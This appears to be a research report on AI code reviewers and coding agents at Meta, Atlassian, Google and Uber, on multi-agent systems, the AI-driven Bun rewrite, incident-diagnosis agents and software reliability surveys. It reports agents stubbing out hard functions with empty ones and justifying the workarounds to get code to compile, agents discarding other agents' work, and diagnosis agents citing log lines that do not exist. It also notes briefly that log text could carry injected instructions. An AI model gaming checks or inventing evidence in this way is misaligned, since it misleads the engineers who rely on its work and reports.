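Meta already merges changes made by fixed transformations without any review. A trial of merging other changes this way could start with the safest 5% and stop early if incidents rose. A more cautious trial would have people review a random sample of AI-approved changes before merging and count the faults they found. This would measure what the AI reviewer misses, at least among faults people can see.

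The trial would have to be large because incidents are rare. If RADAR's rate is one fiftieth of 0.17%, or about 3 incidents per 100,000 changes, reliably detecting a doubling would take roughly 700,000 changes in each group. At its busiest, RADAR reviews 700,000 changes in four weeks, so a trial is possible but could take several months. Reverts are more common, so measuring them would produce a result sooner.

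Meta has already run a randomised trial of code review on high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues assigned an additional, expert human reviewer to about half of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Authors who tried to merge without that reviewer's approval saw a warning that they could override. Comments rose by 6%, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The number of changes whose final version was no longer high-risk rose by 9.6%, while processing time rose by only 0.45%.

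This trial shows that Meta can randomise review without disrupting its engineers. The researchers measured comments, abandonments and risk scores rather than incidents, so the trial doesn't show that the additional reviewer prevented incidents. An author can lower a change's risk score without making the change safer, for example by splitting it into smaller ones.

### ARCTIC and review by the author

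RADAR's default rules admit only the safest 5% of human-authored changes, which leaves out many features that developers build with an agent's help. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system for AI-written changes that Meta began introducing in spring 2026. In ARCTIC, the developer who directed the agent reviews the result with help from AI.

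ARCTIC first infers the developer's intent from her conversation with the agent, the agent's plan and any linked documents. It doesn't use the code for this, since the code might not do what she wanted. A model then describes what the code does, and another step compares that description with the intent. ARCTIC scores the difference, called drift, from 0 to 100.

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to add voucher codes, and the agent also changes the threshold for the bulk discount. The drift score should rise because nobody requested the second change. It should also rise if the agent leaves out part of the request. Harmless additions, such as a safety check that the code lacked, don't count.

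This gives the reviewer an outside standard, which code review often lacks. But it can't expose a mistake in the developer's own request, such as asking for the order total when the marketing manager meant the total for the goods alone.

ARCTIC's drift score, on a five-level scale, matched the human score for 64% of 118 changes. Most of its errors were off by one level. It was good at recognising changes with no drift or severe drift, but identified only about a third of those with moderate or significant drift.

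A third part of ARCTIC, called Spotlight, picks out the few places in a change that most need attention. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which a human reviewer had found a real problem and 90 clean ones. Spotlight flagged 58% of the problematic changes, compared with 24% for DCR, Meta's existing AI reviewer.

DCR wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean changes and Spotlight about 38%, based on the paper's figures and assuming the overall score is a simple average across all 298 changes. The paper nevertheless states that both systems handle clean changes well. Spotlight catches more problems partly because it flags far more changes, so the improvement seems less clear than the paper claims. Spotlight included the location of the real problem among its first five findings in only 10% of the problematic changes, compared with 3% for DCR.

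These results are also relevant to RADAR, because DCR is one of its two AI reviewers. RADAR applies a much stricter rule, that every edit must be of a harmless kind, so it should reject many of the problematic changes that DCR let through in this test. The test also used a wider range of changes than RADAR accepts. Still, a reviewer that flags a quarter of problematic changes is unlikely to be the main reason for a fiftyfold difference in incidents.

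When drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, the developer can vouch that the change is correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague. Of the changes that developers vouched for, 76% merged without that wait. The developer takes responsibility for the change, but she may share the agent's misunderstanding, especially if her own request caused it.

Maddila and colleagues attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The researchers call the revert rate "slightly elevated", though it is nearly double the rate for standard changes.

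Neither figure means much without the number of self-reviewed changes, which the paper doesn't give. A rate of 0.33% is one in 300, so it could reflect a single revert. Only 78 authors a week completed self-reviews, so the total may have been small, and zero defects would then be likely whether or not the system worked. People also reverted some changes for reasons that the defect count did not include.

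Maddila and colleagues also tested whether seeing the drift score helps developers. Between successive versions of the same change, drift fell by 5.8 points more when the developer could see the score. But developers chose whether to use the new interface, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The result is also only borderline significant, since it depends on a test for an effect in one direction.

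### AI reviewers at Atlassian, Google and Uber

Other large companies have mostly used AI reviewers to comment on changes and left approval to people. Their figures therefore measure how developers respond to comments and provide little evidence about whether software could safely approve changes.

Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, gave its engineers an AI reviewer called RovoDev for a year from June 2024. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *RovoDev Code Reviewer* that engineers changed the relevant code after 38.7% of its comments, compared with 44.5% of human comments. Changes with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.4 hours to merge, while those without took 20.7 hours. They also had 36% fewer human comments (2.9 per change instead of 4.5).

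The paper treats the fall in human comments as a lighter workload for reviewers. The fall would be good news if RovoDev had already made the points people would have raised, but in a test on past changes, it matched a human comment in only 7% of them. Some reviewers may have looked less carefully once they saw that an AI had already reviewed the change. Differences between the two groups of changes could also explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it, because human comments fell across the company after Atlassian introduced the tool.

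Google has automated narrower parts of review. Its AutoCommenter tool checks code against the company's best-practice guides, and code authors resolved about 40% of its comments, according to Maddila and colleagues. Comments can be correct and still not worth making. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), developers who rated the tool's comments gave the example of a missing full stop in a code comment, which human reviewers often let pass. Another Google system suggests edits in response to reviewers' comments, and code authors used these edits to address 7.5% of all comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026).

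That paper also warns against treating a resolved comment as a repaired fault. At Beko, a maker of household appliances, developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but they could close a discussion without fixing the code. Atlassian's measure is stricter because it counts a comment only if the code changes, although the change could still be wrong. Atlassian also trained a filter to keep the kinds of comment that developers usually act on, which raises the figure without necessarily finding more faults.

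Uber's AI reviewer, uReview, covers more than 90% of the company's changes. Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025) report in *uReview* that developers address 65% of its comments, compared with 51% of human reviewers' comments. Uber counts a uReview comment as addressed if it doesn't reappear when the tool is run five more times on the finished change. The human figure comes from internal audits that counted a comment only if the change's author considered it a bug and fixed it. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that uReview is the better reviewer.

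uReview's comments have not removed the queue for human review. *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) reports that engineers waited about three hours for a first review in 2024 and nine hours in 2026. The wait might have been longer without uReview, since changes became larger and more numerous. But as long as a person must approve every change, an AI reviewer can shorten the queue only by making that person faster. Uber's engineers expect to let software approve and merge some changes soon.

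Bond also worries about losing the feedback developers give when they dispute or ignore a comment, because Uber has used that feedback to correct uReview's mistakes. RADAR has a similar problem. A runbook keeps its place partly because people seldom reject its changes, but few people look at those changes once they merge automatically. The rejection rate may then stay low even if the runbook gets worse, and Meta would have to rely on reverts and incidents to notice.

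## Can groups of AI agents build, run and repair production software?

RADAR and uReview each handle one stage of a code change. Some companies go further and give a group of agents a whole project, or have agents investigate failures in live systems. The agents may work for hours using each other's output, most of which no person reads. The result depends heavily on how well the agents check each other and whether they can check their work against anything outside the group.

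### Three common arrangements

Suppose the online shop wants to accept vouchers. A coordinator agent assigns the checkout page to one worker agent, the phone app to another and refunds to a third, then combines their results. Codex and Claude Code can both work this way. The main agent starts subagents, which each have their own conversation and report back to it.

In a fixed line, a planner decides what to change, a coder writes it, a tester tests it, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. The program that runs the agents sets this order, so every job goes through every stage whether or not it needs to.

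Agents can also work in parallel without a coordinator. Several may attempt the same job or take different parts of it, and a final step merges their work. In some systems they exchange messages until they agree, and in others they never communicate.

Agents working in parallel can finish sooner, and Khullar and colleagues found that an agent with a new conversation judges code better than the agent that has just written it. But each agent knows only what the others pass on. If the coordinator doesn't tell the agent writing the refund code that customers can't combine vouchers with the staff discount, that agent has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, its code may still pass its own tests.

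### How small errors add up

Suppose a job needs ten steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any wrong step makes the whole job fail. If the errors are independent, the job succeeds 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it succeeds about 36% of the time.

A check after each step helps only if it catches errors. If it catches a share c of them and the agent repairs those, the chance that the job succeeds is

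(1 − 0.05 × (1 − c))¹⁰

In a single reading, Dong's AI reviewer caught 10.7% of the faults that had passed the visible tests. A check that caught the same share would raise the success rate from 60% to only 63%. The rate would rise to 80% if the check caught 55% of faults, the best result on the Django changes, and to 99.5% if it caught 99%, the result on planted faults.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it ignores false rejections. Dong's reviewer also flagged about 4.5% of correct programs, and 29% of the unneeded fixes that Farrag tested broke the program or didn't run. If all these rates applied at every step, the job would succeed only 56% of the time, less often than with no check. This is only an illustration, since the figures come from different experiments, but it shows how a weak reviewer can do harm when the next agent always follows its advice.

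Real errors tend to cluster in difficult jobs, so more jobs have no errors than the formula predicts. Some errors are also easy to detect, such as those that stop the code from compiling. A mistake in the plan is more dangerous, because the coder, tester and reviewer may all work from that plan and get results that agree despite the mistake.

### How groups of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues collected records of groups of agents at work and classified their failures. Their taxonomy, MAST, covers 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks and has 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Some failures come from the system's design, such as an unclear task or role. Others arise when agents misunderstand each other or when nobody checks the result properly.

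Many of these failures could also happen to an agent working alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to agents that diagnose software failures. It puts disobeying the task's instructions at 11.8%, accepting wrong output as correct at 9.1% and failing to ask for clarification at 6.8%, compared with only 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input and 0.8% for withholding information. Failed checks were a strong sign that the whole task would fail.

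According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in groups of agents that forecast events. In a group that worked in a fixed sequence, later agents didn't check whether earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the group still produced a confident forecast. In a group whose members criticised each other's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

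Such failures can be hard to notice from outside. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. Even language models that compared the final answers with the correct ones sometimes disagreed about what had failed.

### One agent or several?

A group of agents usually uses more computing than a single agent, so a fair test has to give both the same amount. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this when comparing a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

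Whether a group of agents did better than a single agent depended mostly on whether the task could be divided. On financial research, where agents can read different documents at once, groups did 57% to 81% better. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, they did 39% to 70% worse. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. In a group, a coordinator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an unnecessary inventory check to another and the crafting to a third.

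On tasks based on bug reports from real software projects, all four kinds of group did worse than a single agent, by 2% to 15%. Each model attempted 20 of these tasks in each arrangement, so one task changes a score by five percentage points, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

The paper also reports that agents working independently amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The groups failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

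The budgets were only roughly equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the coordinated group 27.7, with no apparent limit on computing per attempt. If the groups did use more computing, a stricter limit would probably have made them look worse.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on larger jobs. The agents had to build whole programs, which hidden tests scored. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, they could also run a finished copy of the program they were rebuilding and compare its output with their own version's. The table gives the results for 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks.

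| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents raised the score by 1 to 5 points at about three times the cost. The gain is uncertain because two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single task.

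At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the group or better. After spending $3, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone passed 67.6% of the tests, while the group passed none. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, and the group had not yet joined the program's parts together.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but a single agent could often get much of the same benefit more cheaply. On atlas, a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its own checks passed, although it had passed only 47% of the hidden tests. It reached 77% with subagents, and 75% alone after being given a one-sentence instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code.

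Across 16 hard tasks, that sentence raised scores by 6.7 points on average and cost 50% more, while subagents raised them by 8.8 points and cost 275% more. Much of the sentence's benefit came from a few tasks, and the median gain was only 1.3 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked longer before stopping, the sentence didn't help and subagents added only 2.8 points.

The evidence for groups is stronger on very long jobs. Lyu and colleagues let agents work for up to 20 hours on three hard tasks. On two of the tasks, the group eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, though one of those differences could be due to chance. The single agent tended to get stuck. In one run, it spent an hour checking only how the program coloured text, because that was the only open item in its notes. Clearing its conversation every three hours gave it a faster start than continuing the old one,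 but the final scores were usually close.

Groups also wrote tidier code. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol alone put all 7,728 lines in a single file, while the group spread its code across 22 files. Splitting the code up should make the program easier for people to maintain, a benefit the test scores don't measure.

Splitting code review among several agents doesn't seem to help much either. Some systems have separate agents review different aspects of quality. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that a single agent did about as well as such groups, and sometimes better, at writing review comments and revising code. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared one agent with a planner and an executor in a test on office software. Using the pair modestly improved weaker models' results, mostly on tasks with several dependent steps, but it cost 43%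 more with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A team that wants better code for its money should therefore usually try one agent with more thorough checks before it tries a group of agents. Speed can be a better reason to use a group. On library-writing tasks, where the tests checked each part separately, GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 19 minutes with subagents and 27 minutes alone.

### Sixty-four agents rewrite Bun

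Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000.

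Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking good. But he gives unusually full details, including the mistakes. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers one year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that estimates for rewrites are often too low because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

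Each piece of code in the project went through the same steps. One Claude wrote or repaired it, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their suggestions. Up to 16 of these sequences ran at once. Each reviewer started in a new conversation, saw only the change, and was told to assume the code was wrong. The reviewers caught some subtle errors, including code that compiled without errors but released memory that another part of the program was still using.

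Sumner first discussed with Claude how to translate each pattern from Zig to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. When something went wrong, he usually changed the process instead of fixing the code himself. At one point, agents assigned to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

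The main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which has more than 60,000 tests containing about 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the change after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted. He read much of the new code alongside the old, but he couldn't have read all million lines closely in 11 days.

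By early July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, a Zig statement that checks an assumption always runs the code inside it, while the Rust equivalent leaves that code out of the finished product. In one such statement, the omitted code added a file to a list, so Bun's development server stopped updating some pages correctly, although the test build worked.

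Another fault should have been easier to catch. An agent used 64 as a placeholder where the original used 2,048, and nobody replaced it, even though a comment marked it as temporary. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig version.

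Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, but the figure includes only those that people had noticed. The new version was still a preview when Sumner published it, although Claude Code had been running on the preview since June. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the preview's version number in his own copy of Claude Code. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one.

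The project can't show how much the AI reviewers contributed. Sumner describes three bugs they caught but gives no total, and he didn't try the same work without them. The tests would have caught some of the same bugs later.

### Why a rewrite is easier to check than a new program

Missing specifications cause much less trouble in a rewrite, because the old program shows what the new one should do. If an agent doesn't know how Bun should treat an odd input, it can run the old version to find out. But nobody can look up whether the shop's vouchers should also pay for delivery.

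Bun's tests existed before the agents wrote any Rust, so their expected outputs couldn't have been based on faults in the new code. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than the language of either version, so they could run unchanged on both. Few programs have such a thorough test suite. If a company used agents to rewrite a poorly tested program, every test might still pass, but that would be much weaker evidence that the new code works.

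An existing program only helps if agents test against it thoroughly. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol could compare its work with the original at any time, yet it often tested too narrowly. When it rebuilt skeema, another database tool, the tests it wrote never connected to a database. Old tests also can't catch mistakes the old program already makes, as Bun's copied fault shows.

Some new programs also come with outside checks. Lyu and colleagues cite a project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel probably wouldn't have started if the compiler had made serious mistakes, but most business software has no test like that.

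### From an alert to its cause

Once software is live, agents can help find out why it fails. A large website usually consists of many small programs, called services, that call one another over a network. Many companies run them on Kubernetes, a system that starts copies of each service and directs traffic to them. The services produce metrics (measurements such as the number of requests per minute), traces (records of which service called which) and logs (lines of text about what a program did).

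An investigation normally starts with an alert about a symptom, such as customers seeing errors. The cause may be several services away from the symptom, and most of the system's records are unrelated to the cause. The agent compares records from before and during the failure, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and looks for evidence that would confirm or rule it out. Someone then has to make the repair.

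*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in detail. Customers of a test shop saw errors because the shopping cart couldn't reach the inventory service. The inventory service was working, but a Kubernetes setting that should have directed traffic to it pointed to nothing. The service logged no errors because it received no requests.

GPT-6 Luna, which could write its own database queries, found the cause in 31 of them. In one case, it counted the failed calls for each service and saw that the cart was failing. It then found 1,291 log lines showing that the inventory service had refused the cart's connections. To check this, it looked at the inventory service's traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and it named that service as the cause.

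Two more elaborate systems used the same model and wrongly named the cart. One follows written procedures, and the procedure it chose didn't include reading the logs. The other, a group of agents with separate roles, traces calls from one service to the next. It looked only at the calls each service received, so it couldn't detect a service that had stopped receiving any.

Across 90 incidents, three simple set-ups that left the investigation to the model named a correct cause first in 65% to 77% of cases. Five published systems with more fixed steps did so in 16% to 53%, and conventional statistical methods in 6% to 39%. Whenever a published system beat the best statistical method, at least one simple set-up was more accurate than that system and cost no more. Bi and colleagues didn't test whether any of the published systems would improve without their fixed steps, so other differences between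 the systems may also have contributed to the gap.

### How often agents find the cause

Scores vary widely between benchmarks, mainly because the benchmarks count different things as success.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether agents can find the causes of 59 Kubernetes incidents. An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any of the causes. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so an agent that names one correct cause and one wrong one scores 50%. The best model scored 47% when the benchmark came out in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

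Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, tested 11 models on 500 incidents. On average, the models named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of cases, but they named at least one correct service in 76.0%. (On the original OpenRCA, the score-listing site LLM Stats gives Claude Opus 4.6 34.9%.)

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Exactly the right causes | 20.7%, average of 11 models |
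| OpenRCA 2.0 | At least one correct service | 76.0%, average of 11 models |
| ITBench-AA | Every cause, with marks lost for wrong ones | 56.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The 90 incidents of Bi and colleagues | First answer is a correct cause | 87.0%, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex |

An agent that is right 87% of the time can be a lot of help to an engineer deciding where to look first, especially since GPT-6.1 Sol can answer in under a minute. But an agent that has to repair everything unsupervised needs to score much closer to 100% on the stricter measures.

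Real incidents are probably harder than those in the benchmark, because Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several separate faults, cases where the records held no evidence of the fault, and cases where the system was already malfunctioning. These exclusions make the benchmark fairer, but an engineer on call can't exclude such cases.

### Wrong diagnoses

An agent can name the right service for the wrong reason. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, models named a correct service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom through a verified chain of events in only 61.5%. Roughly one in five of the answers that named a correct service lacked a sound explanation. This matters for the repair because an engineer who knows only that the inventory service is involved might restart it when the problem is a setting elsewhere.

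Agents sometimes invent their explanations of failures. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) ran six openly available models through 48,000 simulated failures and identified 16 kinds of faulty reasoning, including citing alerts or log entries that didn't exist. The University of Waterloo's *Software engineering researchers win ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award at FORGE 2026* adds that the diagnoses often sounded plausible, and that accuracy fell as the agents' set-up became more complex. A simple program could check whether a quoted log line is real, which a tired engineer may not do in the middle of the night.

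Early mistakes also spread to later steps. Wang, Liao and Wu (2026) note in *STAR* that an error in gathering evidence can carry through to the final diagnosis. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applied MAST to 310 incident investigations and found that those by Gemini 3 Flash had an average of 2.6 kinds of failure each.

Longer investigations aren't necessarily better. At the launch of ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 took 31 turns per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 and scored 30%. Agents that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their list of causes. In the study by Bi and colleagues, more reasoning effort raised accuracy by only a few points.

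Choosing a stronger model helped more, mostly by making the answers more consistent. When GPT-6 Luna investigated the same incidents three times, it got about a third of them right in some attempts but not in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this fell to 7% or 8%. A team could therefore run a cheap model several times and treat disagreement as a warning, though matching answers can still be wrong.

### Permission to read and permission to act

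An agent with read-only access can look at records but can't change anything. If its diagnosis is wrong, the engineers lose some time. An agent with write access can restart services, change settings, restore an earlier version or delete data, so a wrong diagnosis can cause a second failure. The benchmarks above measure only diagnosis, and their agents work from recorded data, so they provide little evidence of how safe it would be to let an agent act.

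Suppose an agent correctly identifies the service that caused the incident in 87 of 100 cases and always acts on its answer. In the other 13, it changes a service that wasn't the cause. If it can only restart services, each mistake may cause a minute of disruption. If it can delete a database, one mistake could outweigh all the correct repairs. The agent's permissions should therefore depend on the worst thing it could do with them as well as on how often it is right.

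The Bun project shows how agents that share write access can disrupt each other's work. Minutes after Sumner started the full translation, agents working in the same folder began running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, including other agents' work. He told them to stop using those commands and divided them among four separate copies of the codebase. Later, some tests used so much memory and disk space that Sumner said they needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He had the operating system limit what they could use, but the machine still crashed several times, and each crash could have been an outage in a live system.

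Read-only access also carries risks. On the same machine, a single slow text search froze the disk for minutes. Logs may contain customers' private data. They may also contain text that outsiders typed into the website, and an attacker could word it as an instruction to the agent.

Between these levels of access, an agent can propose a repair for an engineer to approve, or take actions from a short list that are easy to undo, such as returning to the previous version. Approval is useful only if the engineer checks the evidence. Stack Overflow's April survey found that most organisations still require approval before an agent changes a system.

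Unlike a new feature, a repair to a live system can be checked against an outside signal, the alert that prompted it. If customers still see errors, the repair has failed. But an alert can stop while the cause remains. The old version of Bun, for example, leaked about 3 MB of memory every time it built a project. An agent that restarted the program whenever memory ran low would stop the alert each time without fixing the leak.

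Permanently fixing that fault requires changing the code, and that change can go through the same review and tests as any other. The Bun team handles faults found by automated testing this way. A program continuously feeds unusual inputs to Bun and sends any failure to Claude, which writes a test that reproduces it and proposes a fix. People review each fix. After 100 billion runs, this process had produced about 15 changes, few enough for people to read them all.

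Before a company grants an agent write access, it can find out how far to trust the agent with the company's incidents. It can give the agent read-only access for a few months, record each of the agent's diagnoses before the engineers reach theirs, and compare the two once the engineers have settled on the cause. It should also record the repair the agent would have made, because a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe repair.

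## Has software become less reliable as AI spread through its development?

Software has probably become less reliable at companies that use AI heavily, but nobody knows by how much. Surveys and companies' own records mostly link AI to more failures, but they don't separate its effect from other changes over the same period. The clearest cases of damage involve agents that deleted live data, which better code review would not have prevented.

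The answer also depends on whether reliability is measured per change or by the total number of incidents. If a company merges twice as many changes and the same share cause incidents, each change is as safe as before, but customers face twice as many incidents. AI could therefore make software less reliable for customers by increasing the number of changes, even if it writes code as well as people do.

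### What developers and managers report

The best-known survey is DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), with nearly 5,000 respondents. People who had adopted AI more fully reported that their teams delivered more changes, but less stably. DORA measured instability by two ratios. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made only because of a production incident. Because both are shares, a team doesn't score worse just by deploying more often.

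The difference was small, at no more than about 0.2 standard deviations of instability for each standard deviation of AI adoption. DORA compared people with similar traits, working environments and processes, but warns that AI may not have caused the difference. For example, a company in a hurry might both push its developers to use AI and take less care with releases.

DORA's measure of adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem, and how much they trust its output. A developer whose team has just had an outage because of AI will probably trust it less, and will then count as a lighter adopter. The real link between adoption and instability could therefore be stronger than the survey suggests.

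In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% fall in throughput. In the 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability. The two surveys measured adoption differently, so comparing them can't show whether the link with instability grew stronger or weaker.

Yet heavier users of AI also reported better code. In the 2025 survey, 59% of respondents thought AI had improved their code and only 10% thought it had made their code worse. DORA's explanation is that AI helps individual developers write code, whereas instability depends on how the whole organisation tests and releases software. Another possible explanation is that developers judge code partly by its appearance, and AI-written code tends to look good even when faulty.

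DORA checked whether instability did less harm among heavier AI users and found no evidence that it did. Unstable delivery was still associated with more burnout and worse products. These results don't support some people's argument that instability matters less now because a team with AI can repair its mistakes quickly.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised to see throughput improve before instability falls, since teams are always under pressure to move faster. If he is right, the instability may be temporary. But DORA's survey was answered in June and July 2025, and Stack Overflow's surveys suggest that the use of agents at work nearly doubled in the year to April 2026. The DORA figures mostly describe developers with AI assistants and are less informative about teams whose agents write whole changes.

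In a more recent survey, Undo, which sells debugging tools, questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. As Stokel-Walker reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026), 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

That figure would be unsurprising even if AI wrote code as safely as people do. Suppose a company has ten incidents in six months, and AI wrote 15% of its changes. If AI-written changes are no riskier than others, the chance that at least one of the ten incidents came from an AI-written change is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Presumably, nearly every large company could also name an incident linked to human-written code. The leaders also decided for themselves what counted as a link, and Undo has a commercial interest in companies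 worrying about bugs.

The survey's other results are more informative about how the work has changed. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it, and that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. These are managers' guesses about their engineers' work, and they don't show an increase because there are no equivalent figures from before AI. Still, 79% said that their release cycles were no faster than before, and managers who have paid for AI tools have little reason to say so if it isn't true. These companies have complex codebases and build software whose failures have serious consequences, so the result may not apply to start-ups.

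### What company records count

Telemetry, data that software collects automatically from the systems developers use, does not rely on people's opinions. The most widely quoted figures come from Faros, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* compares Faros' 2025 data, from more than 10,000 developers, with its 2026 data, from 22,000. The table gives the changes that Faros associates with AI use.

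| Measure | 2025 data | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
| Size of a change | +154% | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per merged change | Not measured | +242.7% |

The last row would mean that a merged change is now more than three times as likely to cause an incident. If that is right, it is by far the strongest evidence that AI has made software less reliable.

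There are reasons to doubt the size of the 242% rise in incidents per merged change. Combined with the 16.2% rise in merged changes, it implies about four times as many incidents per developer, but bugs per developer rose by only 54%. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post that gives the same 242% figure, reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would be merging fewer than half as many changes as before, but Faros found that the developers it studied were merging more.

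The most likely explanation is that the averages cover different teams or weight them differently. For example, a small team that goes from one incident to four over the same number of changes has a 300% increase, and a few such teams can raise an average of percentages without adding many incidents. Faros' table contains only percentage changes, so a reader can't check this. The two datasets also cover different groups of companies, and Faros gives this as a reason the growth in change size differs so much between them. This difference could also explain part of the apparent worsening in bugs from 2025 to 2026.

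Even if incidents per change did triple, faulty AI-written code might not be the main reason. Faros also found that 31% more changes merged with no review, and larger changes are harder to review. A team that stopped reviewing its human-written changes would probably have more incidents too. AI caused the increase in changes either way, but the remedy depends on the reason. Better models would help if the code is faulty, while overloaded reviewers need fewer or smaller changes.

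DORA and Faros disagree about which organisations are at risk. DORA concludes that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses, so organisations with good engineering practices benefit and badly run ones suffer. Faros found that quality got worse even at companies whose engineering was strong before AI. Faros attributes the disagreement to method, since DORA's surveys record how developers feel about their work, while Faros's telemetry records what their systems produce. However, if a company changes how it logs incidents, telemetry can show a change in the number of incidents when there was none.

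Many writers credit Faros' numbers to DORA. The J-Curve post misattributes the 242% figure this way, and Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* misattributes two of Faros' 2025 results, the 21% rise in completed tasks and the 98% rise in merged changes. The mistake is easy to make because Faros published its figures in an article about DORA's report. It gives a vendor's data the authority of a large, independent-looking survey, and readers who see the same figure under both names may think two studies agree.

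Records from individual companies are more encouraging. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes while AI use grew. The very low incident rate of Meta's RADAR is not conclusive, because Meta selects the safest changes for it.

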